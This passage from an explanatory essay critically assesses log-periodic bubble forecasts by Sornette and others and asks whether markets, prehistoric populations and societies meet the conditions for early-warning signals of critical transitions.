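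In the third and much larger round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, identified 27 bubbles in November 2010 and forecast a time window for the end of 25 of them. They later gave each forecast a "somewhat subjective" score of 1, 0 or −1. At least 15 of the 25 forecasts scored 1 and at least three scored −1.

The cases behind this apparent success rate of 60 per cent or more are far from independent. At least 20 of the 25 assets, and at least 13 of the 15 top scorers, had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data. In effect, the group counted one worldwide dip in prices as many successes. Also, 21 of the 25 wider windows opened before 10 November, so a correction at the time of publication automatically fell inside them.

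Some of the bubbles had not ended, either. Cotton had a 60 per cent window of two days, 12 and 13 November, and received the top score because its price fell sharply. But by March 2011 it cost more than two dollars a pound, well above its November high. Silver received a 0 for its window of 13 to 18 November, and its price in Swiss francs then rose by more than half before the end of April.

A fairer test would apply the same windows to assets in which the model had found no bubble and count how many passed. The first round had no such comparison group, and the summary of the third round mentions none. The experiment is convincing evidence that the group made its forecasts in advance, but it does not show that they were better than guesses.

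### Critics and replies

David Brée and co-authors argued in 2013 that the estimate of the critical time, T, changes considerably when the input data change, and called T a "sloppy" parameter. Sornette replies that some error is inevitable, because the crash is a random event that becomes more probable as T approaches. The crash will usually come before T, so the model should tend to give dates that are too late.

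This follows from the model, but it explains errors in only one direction. It also makes the forecasts harder to refute. In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) defend a theory in which the crash may come before T or not at all, and Sornette adds elsewhere that a bubble can end in a plateau or a slow decline. A forecast can therefore count as a success whether the price crashes, levels off or declines slowly. The clearest failure would be a price that kept accelerating past T, as cotton's did.

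Many studies also start from a crash that has already happened. Sornette shows good fits to prices in the one or two years before eight peaks in the Hong Kong market, each followed by a fall of more than 15 per cent. To estimate the false alarm rate, one would also have to count the equally good fits that were not followed by a crash.

Bianchetti, Ricci and Scaringi (2017), in *Are cryptocurrencies real financial bubbles?*, combined the model with a separate statistical test. They reported that bubble signals in Bitcoin in December 2017 and January 2018 anticipated large crashes. The first version of the paper is dated 23 December 2017, about a week after Bitcoin's peak. They also reported a signal for Ether in mid-June 2017, ahead of a crash on 12 June, which leaves almost no time for a warning.

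### A forecast for 2025

*Magnificent 7* (Grobys, 2025) used the model to forecast a change of regime in the largest American technology shares between February and June 2025. The data ended on 17 January 2025. Grobys submitted the article two weeks later, but it appeared only in October. Four of the seven companies passed the statistical test, which checks whether the gap between the price and the fitted curve keeps closing. The predicted critical time was mid-February for Alphabet, and between 15 May and 9 June for Apple, Microsoft and Amazon.

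Alphabet peaked on 4 February and lost nearly 30 per cent by early April, which fits the forecast well, but it was back above its February high by September. The other three fell most steeply in early April, after the United States announced new tariffs, and were recovering by their predicted dates. Microsoft closed at a record on 5 June, within days of its critical time, and continued to rise. The simultaneous collapse that Grobys had warned could destabilise the financial system did not happen. Nvidia, another of the seven, was up 40 per cent for the year, according to The Week's *AI*. The article treats government policy as an outside shock that can disrupt the forecast, so the April fall is not clear evidence for or against it.

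The most accurate date came from the fit for Meta, which gave a critical time of 11 February. The shares peaked on 14 February and then lost a third of their value. But Grobys had good reason to distrust this date, because Meta failed the statistical test and its fitted curve implied a share price with about 2,300 digits at the critical time. A worthless fit can evidently produce an accurate date, so a few accurate dates are weak evidence that the method works.

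The four accepted fits have problems too. The value of m was 0.984 for Apple and 0.9999 for Microsoft, which means practically exponential growth rather than the faster-than-exponential growth that defines a bubble in this model. Grobys also treated nearly nine years of prices as one bubble, about three times the longest period that Sornette's group used in 2010.

Grobys repeated each fit 20 times, removing more of the early data each time, and concluded that the dates were stable. For Amazon, 18 of the 20 repeats put the critical time exactly 121 trading days after the end of the data. Estimates from noisy prices should vary at least a little, so the search had probably reached the limit of its permitted range. In that case, the date reflects that limit rather than the prices.

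Other dated forecasts from the same model will take longer to judge. Grobys has also estimated critical times of 6 October 2029 for gold, about 2050 for the S&P 500 and 2140 for Bitcoin.

One forecast from September 2026 does not use this model, but it will be easier to score because it gives index levels for specific dates, so no one has to decide what counts as the end of a bubble. Ma (2026), in *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%*, reports that analysts expect American shares to crash in 2027. Colliander (2026), in *AI-bubblan kan spricka*, reports that James Reilly of Capital Economics expects the S&P 500 to end 2026 at 8,250 points and 2027 at 6,500.

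## Whether social and economic systems meet the theorem's conditions

A market forecast can fail because the forecaster had poor data or a poor formula, or because the market is not the kind of system that the reduction theorem describes. The failure does not show which of these was the cause. Researchers can examine the last possibility without waiting for more crashes.

The theorem applies to a society only if the society has an attractor to leave, follows a rule that stays the same while the parameters drift, and changes smoothly. A forecaster also needs parameters that outside forces change slowly, few directions in which the society's state changes slowly, people whose reactions to the forecast do not change the outcome, and enough comparable episodes to test the method. Without these further conditions, the theorem may still hold, but it will be hard to use for warnings.

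### An attractor to leave

Economies grow, and so do most populations that leave good records, so neither has an obvious resting state. The usual reply is to measure something relative to the growth. Suppose a government borrows 2 per cent of national income each year on top of its interest payments, pays 2 per cent interest, and national income grows by 4 per cent a year. The debt grows for ever, but the ratio q of debt to income obeys

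dq/dt = 0.02 − (0.04 − 0.02)q

and settles at 1, or 100 per cent of income. The ratio has an attractor even though the debt has none.

The ratio takes 50 years to close about two thirds of any gap between it and its equilibrium. A country that starts with a ratio of 40 per cent reaches 60 per cent after 20 years and 78 per cent after 50, while every parameter stays constant. An analyst could easily mistake this rise for a drift towards a threshold. The theorem describes motion close to an equilibrium, and a country like this may never have been close to its equilibrium.

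Early farming populations raise the same doubt. According to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, the population of most regions boomed after the first farmers arrived and declined within a few hundred years, then went through further booms and busts on a rising trend. *The Invisible Cliff*, a modelling study, shows how such a population can suddenly fall into hardship without any attractor disappearing. If 100 settlers double their number every 50 years in a valley that can feed 10,000, they take 232 years to fill a quarter of it and only another 100 to fill the rest. The population then goes quickly from comfort to lasting deprivation because it is reaching an equilibrium, whereas a system undergoing a critical transition is leaving one.

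Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan nevertheless found signs of critical slowing down before the European busts. They used more than 13,000 radiocarbon dates from more than 2,000 sites in nine regions, according to IFLScience's *Warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations*. Each date is a range of probable years, and they summed the ranges to produce a curve that stands in for population. Their abstract, which Phys.org reprinted in *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016), reports that autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse in seven of the nine regions. In the Paris Basin, the population grew fairly steadily for over 1,200 years and collapsed about 6,225 years ago. Warning signs appeared there 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, the first almost six centuries before the collapse.

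If each indicator were as likely to rise as to fall, the probability of both rising in at least seven of the nine regions would be between about 0.1 per cent, if the two indicators were independent, and 9 per cent, if they always moved together. Neighbouring regions also shared a climate and a way of farming, so the nine regions are not fully independent tests.

The curve itself is a bigger worry, because a date's range often covers a century or more, which makes nearby points on the curve resemble each other whatever the population did. Downey and his co-authors checked this with simulations and concluded that errors in converting radiocarbon ages to calendar years, uneven sampling and the decay of older remains were unlikely to explain the pattern. Critics of summed dates object that the method mixes real change with uncertainty about the dates. In its defence, *The Neolithic Demographic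 Transition in Europe* shows that the curves agree with an independent measure, the proportion of young people in cemeteries. This agreement is good support for the long rises and falls, but the warning signs depend on small fluctuations around them, which the cemetery data cannot confirm.

An experiment gives much better evidence that social attractors exist. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, random pairs within a group saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on one name. The researchers then added a minority of confederates who always used the same alternative name.

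In five groups the minority was smaller than 25 per cent, and on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name in the final round. Converts went back to the old name. In the other five groups the minority was between 25 and 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the others switched. The largest minority to fail was 21 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single confederate, and only the larger one succeeded.

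A simplified version of their model shows that this threshold is a fold. Let C be the committed share of the group and p the share of the other members who use the new name. A random partner uses it with probability

q = C + (1 − C)p

If people adopt whichever name was more common in their last 12 meetings, with ties split evenly, then p, the share of uncommitted people using the new name, settles where it equals the probability that most of 12 partners used that name. When the committed share of the population, C, is 0.21, there are two stable states, one with p near 2 per cent and one in which nearly everyone has switched, with an unstable state between them. As C rises to about 0.242, p in the lower state rises to 10 per cent, where that state merges with the unstable one and disappears. Centola and colleagues put the threshold at 24.3 per cent for large populations in their simulations.

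The researchers do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal value, and in their model it takes a larger minority to persuade people with longer memories. They also paid participants to agree, which created the two attractors. Because the size of each minority was constant, the experiment is evidence for a threshold but not for warning signs as a group approaches one.

### Rules that stay the same

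Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, accept that the language of attractors and basins has limits because societies change their laws, technologies and norms. They write that a society under stress may deform its basins of attraction, merge them or turn into a different system.

Many rule changes, though, are changes of parameter. A tax reform changes a number in the equation but not its form. A rule also only has to last much longer than the system takes to recover from a disturbance, so a market that recovers in days can be treated as having fixed rules even if lawmakers rewrite them every few years.

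This reply is weakest near a fold, where recovery slows. Suppose an economy recovers in three months and its government changes an important rule every four years, so there is time for sixteen recoveries between changes. When the economy has covered 99 per cent of the distance to a fold, recovery takes ten times as long, or two and a half years, and there is no longer time for even two recoveries between changes.

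Some changes also introduce a quantity that the old equation did not contain. Without deposit insurance, a saver who expects others to withdraw their money has good reason to do the same, so even a sound bank can have two attractors, one calm and one a run. Insurance removes that reason. An economist can add a parameter for insurance afterwards, but would have had no reason to include it in a model fitted to bank records from before deposit insurance existed.

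Evidence from prehistory suggests that disasters may also change the societies that live through them. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, again using radiocarbon dates. Populations with more frequent downturns lost a smaller share of their people in each one and recovered more fully. Frequency accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in the depth of downturns and 29 per cent of the variation in recovery. In dx/dt = a + x − x³, by contrast, recovery from a shock depends on a and the size of the shock, not on how many shocks came before.

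The interpretation is plausible, but the pattern could also arise without any learning. Long, deep downturns leave a region less time for further ones, so frequent downturns will tend to be short and shallow. Still, the median downturn lasted 98 years, and few people would argue that a society follows a fixed rule for that long. The condition is much easier to believe for a market over a few weeks.

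### Smooth change

The theorem applies to systems with smooth rules, but some economic changes are abrupt. A borrower either defaults or does not, and American exchanges halt all trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day, as it did four times in March 2020. When a rule has a kink or a jump, an equilibrium can vanish without any slowing down beforehand.

The best reply is that abrupt individual changes add up to a smooth total when there are many of them. Sornette and Osorio make a related argument for describing complex systems on a coarser scale. Nobody can follow the 10²⁵ or so molecules of air in an office, but a simple law connects their pressure, volume and temperature. Similarly, each lender may have a sharp limit for calling in a loan, while the share of lenders who have done so changes smoothly with the price.

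Let x be the price of an asset relative to its normal level, a an outside influence on it, and F(x) the share of lenders whose limit lies above x and who have therefore called in their loans. Their borrowers have to sell, which pushes the price down:

dx/dt = a − x − F(x)

The limits follow a bell curve around −1. The table shows what happens as *a* falls from 0, for different amounts of variety among lenders.

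| Standard deviation of the limits | Value of a at which the upper state vanishes | Part of the approach still ahead when the recovery rate has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all the same) | −1.00 | Recovery never slows |
| 0.05 | −0.88 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | −0.65 | 4% |
| 0.3 | −0.55 | 9% |

Even a little variety makes the rule smooth, so the theorem applies in the last three rows. But the slowing down comes very late. When the recovery rate has halved, 29 per cent of the approach is still ahead in dx/dt = a + x − x³, compared with 0.5 to 9 per cent in these rows. A market can therefore satisfy the theorem's condition and still give forecasters almost no warning.

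Averaging also fails when a rule such as a trading halt binds everyone at once, or when one institution is so large that its default makes up much of the total. The theorem does not apply in these cases, which require the separate theory of bifurcations in non-smooth systems.

### Parameters that the system moves itself

To see what the feedback between crashes and trust does to a forecast, let x be the mood of a market in dx/dt = a + x − x³ and let a be trust. Now suppose that trust responds to the mood:

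a = p + 0.5x

where only p comes from outside. Substituting this gives dx/dt = p + 1.5x − x³. As p falls, the confident state vanishes at p = −0.707, where x is 0.707 and trust is −0.354.

An analyst who treated trust as external would expect the collapse at a = −0.385 and would think it was still some way off. Using the equation with a held fixed, the analyst would calculate a recovery rate of 0.5 when the true rate is zero. Someone who measured the market's actual recovery from shocks would do better, because that measurement includes the response of trust.

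Feedback can also remove a fold. If a central bank eases credit whenever the mood worsens, so that a = p − x, the equation becomes dx/dt = p − x³, which has no fold for any p. Both cases are compatible with the theorem, because we can always treat trust as a state variable instead of a parameter, but the bifurcations of the enlarged system may be quite different from those of the original equation. *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models* (Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand, 2024) reviews many models that treat both human behaviour and the environment as state variables.

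Some systems may not need any outside drift to reach a threshold. In the model that Sornette and Osorio describe, every place has its own level of activity S and its own control parameter μ:

dS/dt = χ(μS + 2βS³ − S⁵)

For positive β, activity jumps to a high level when μ passes zero. The value of μ depends on the steepness of a second quantity, like the slope of a sandpile. While a place is inactive, small random changes can steepen the slope. Once activity starts, it spreads the material and flattens the slope again at a rate set by a constant α.

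If α is larger than χ, so that flattening is faster than the growth of activity, the model produces avalanches of all sizes, and the sizes follow a power law. If α is smaller, runaway avalanches as large as the whole system, which Sornette calls dragon-kings, appear among the small ones.

In the first case, the system keeps returning to the threshold, so an alarm that measures closeness to the threshold would be on nearly all the time and would not show whether the next avalanche will be small or enormous. In the second, the dragon-kings might leave detectable traces beforehand. Applying this distinction to debt requires knowing whether defaults reduce borrowing faster than panic spreads, which may well differ from one crisis to the next.

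Of the candidates that Sornette and Cauwels list, world food prices come closest to an external parameter, at least for a small country that imports its grain. Unrest in Tunisia, for example, has little effect on the price of wheat. Some feedback remains, because governments that fear unrest may ban exports, as several rice producers did in 2008, and so raise the price for everyone else.

### How many slow directions

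One variable is enough to describe a system near the bifurcation if the system recovers much more slowly in one direction than in the rest. Close connections within the world economy can help meet this condition. Suppose 100 identical banks each follow dx/dt = a + x − x³, with an extra pull of strength d towards the average of all banks. A disturbance that moves all the banks together has the eigenvalue λ = 1 − 3x², while one that moves some up and others down by the same total has the eigenvalue λ − d, so it dies out faster.

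At the fold, λ is zero. If d = 1, disturbances in the 99 other directions shrink to about a third of their size in one unit of time, and a single variable describes the banking system well. If d = 0.01, the same shrinkage takes 100 units, and if d = 0, all 100 directions are neutral. Loosely connected banks are therefore harder to describe with one variable. If the banks form five groups with strong links inside and weak links between them, the system will have about five slow variables, and a forecaster who follows only the average may miss the group that is about to fail.

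The theorem allows any number of neutral directions, but it is harder to use when there are many. A reduced equation with five variables can behave in far more ways than the fold and Hopf bifurcations describe, so the reduction loses much of its appeal.

*Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) objects more broadly to the search for a single trigger or threshold in society. It argues that social tipping involves deliberate action, institutions and cultural networks, and works on different scales of time and space from climate tipping. This describes the causes correctly, but a society with many causes of change still follows a single path through their combined values, so one parameter can be enough to describe its position on that path.

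Sornette argues in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) that many political crises happen without a slow drift through a classical bifurcation. A leaked document or a bombing may cause a disturbance that briefly grows, even in a stable system, because of how states, ethnic groups and institutions influence one another. He therefore wants to monitor the whole pattern of influences, not only the direction in which the system recovers most slowly. For 50 actors, this means estimating 2,500 numbers. A year of daily readings for each actor gives 18,250 data points, or about seven per number, and the influences would have to stay constant all year.

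### Forecasts that people act on

In Sophocles's play, Oedipus tries to escape a prophecy that he will kill his father and marry his mother, and he fulfils it by running away. Sornette and Cauwels use the play as an example of a turning point that grows out of the story itself. The play also shows a forecast helping to cause what it predicts, which forecasts of storms and earthquakes do not do.

In the model dx/dt = a + x − x³, where x is the market's mood, a confident market collapses when a falls to −0.385. If a public warning lowers a by 0.1, a warning issued at a = −0.2 reduces x from 0.88 to 0.79 and does no further harm, but one issued at a = −0.3 causes a collapse by lowering a to −0.4. A warning is therefore most dangerous near the threshold, where it is also most accurate, and a false alarm far from the threshold is comparatively safe.

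People may also act to prevent the crisis, which makes the forecaster's record look worse than it should. If a method detects 16 of 20 approaching crises with no false alarms, and the authorities then prevent half of those 16, the record will show 12 collapses, only 8 of them with a warning, and 8 alarms after which nothing happened. Half of the method's alarms will then look false, although none were. Sornette's group avoided both effects by sealing its bubble forecasts, but nobody could act on the forecasts while they were sealed.

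Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a public forecast can allow for their reaction and still be correct, as long as the reaction is continuous. Suppose that 5 per cent of a bank's customers would withdraw their money without any forecast, and 5 + 0.5p per cent would after a forecast of p per cent. A forecast of 10 per cent is then correct. If withdrawals rise steeply enough over the middle range of forecasts, there can be one correct forecast of a few withdrawals and another of a run, and the forecaster in effect chooses between them.

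The theorem also holds if the forecaster follows a fixed, smooth rule that can be written into the equations. But real forecasters change their methods, and many warnings are simply yes or no, which makes the rule discontinuous.

Sornette's proposed observatory would face this problem constantly. In his proposal, published with the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies in June 2026, he recommends that a large media company build the observatory as a civilian counterpart to military intelligence. It would collect news, social media posts, market prices, official statements and data on people's movements, and calculate from them how strongly activity sets off further activity. It would use the result to estimate how close a region is to a critical transition. It would publish conditional risk maps, which show where a given type of shock would do the most damage, instead of dated predictions.

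It is sensible to describe how a system would respond to a given shock instead of predicting when a crisis will happen. Such a description can be right even if nobody foresees the shock, though it can be tested only against shocks that occur.

Sornette's main example is the 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20 per cent of the world's oil had passed. He lists fragilities that preceded the military strikes, such as low spare capacity and rising insurance premiums, and writes that a proper observatory "would have identified" a shift in the news. He presents no measurements of such a shift and no count of similar shifts that no crisis followed, so the example illustrates the idea without testing it. He also points to reports that Chinese groups use AI and public data to anticipate American military operations in Iran. Detecting fuel deliveries and clusters of aircraft is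 useful, but these are signs of a plan that somebody has already made and have little to do with whether a society is losing stability.

The observatory's reports could change the indicators it measures. Insurers would be obvious subscribers, and if a warning led them to raise premiums, which the observatory treats as a sign of fragility, the increase might justify a stronger warning. The observatory would also measure how long a topic stays in the news without new events, but its own reports would keep the topic there.

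Governments would also react. Sornette wants to track the gap between official reassurance and reports from the field, because organisations often know more about their risks than they admit. This is one of the better ideas in the proposal, but once officials know someone is measuring the gap, they can close it by stopping people in the field from reporting problems.

### Enough comparable episodes

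Downey told the University of Maryland, in *New Research by Sean Downey and Randall Haas Uncovers Warning Signs*, that nobody had found such signals in human populations before, mainly because finding them takes so much data. In his view, only archaeology has long enough records.

The best of these records comes from the American Southwest. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used tree rings in old building timber to count the trees felled each year between about 500 and 1300. Construction grew and collapsed several times, and the collapses coincided with changes in settlement, pottery and architecture. The record provides yearly data on five transformations in one region.

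They suggest that the shared attitude of a society can tip. In their model the average attitude A runs from −1 (content with things as they are) to 1 (wanting change), and next year's value is

tanh(P + cA + noise)

where P is the seriousness of the society's problems and c the pressure to conform. A sudden switch requires c above 1. With c = 2, A moves only from −0.96 to −0.71 while P rises from 0 to 0.53, and then it jumps to 0.99. Meanwhile the autocorrelation from year to year climbs from 0.17 to 1.

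Scheffer and colleagues could not measure the attitudes of people who lived 800 years ago, so they looked for the same signs in the tree counts. They subtracted a smooth trend and generally used 60-year windows. Autocorrelation and variance rose before four of the five transformations. Based on 1,000 randomised series for each period, the combined probability of such strong rises in autocorrelation by chance was 0.0038, and the result held for a broad range of settings. Droughts alone did not explain the pattern, since equally bad or worse harvest years had passed without a collapse.

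This is stronger evidence than most tests on markets have produced, but the analysis covers phases in which construction was growing, and growth alone can raise both the autocorrelation and the standard deviation of the tree counts without any loss of resilience. Suppose that building activity always varies by 30 per cent around its average with an autocorrelation of 0.5, and that the number of surviving, dated timbers varies around it at random. With an average of 10 timbers a year, the recorded autocorrelation is 0.24 and the standard deviation 4.4. With 100 timbers a year, they are 0.45 and 32. The autocorrelation is higher because chance matters less in large counts. Comparison with the randomised series would not reveal this effect, because their statistical properties stay the same from beginning to end.

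The exception is the last and most dramatic transformation, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s after erratic warning signs. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that drought and outside pressure drove this departure, but they admit that the short record could also explain the erratic signs. Yet Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016), in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, found that settlement sizes in the Mesa Verde area became more variable before its transformation in the same period. They found the same in the Zuni area, where the change was not a critical transition, so greater variability did not distinguish a critical transition from another kind of change in these two areas.

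Five episodes are too few to settle this. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least four rises in five would occur 19 per cent of the time, and a single exception can be explained away in many ways. Pooling different societies gives a larger sample but mixes different kinds of events. Of the 154 downturns that Riris and colleagues collected, 48 had environmental causes and 65 had no clear cause. A sudden drought can cause a collapse without any slowing down beforehand, so a test on the whole collection could fail even if the theory were right about some of the downturns.

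There are many episodes to study when the system is a single person. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looks for critical slowing down in students' use of an online mathematics platform before they quit, and also examines false alarms. Thousands of students can leave a platform in a year under nearly the same rules, while a national economy may have one or two comparable collapses in a century, and the rules usually change after each.
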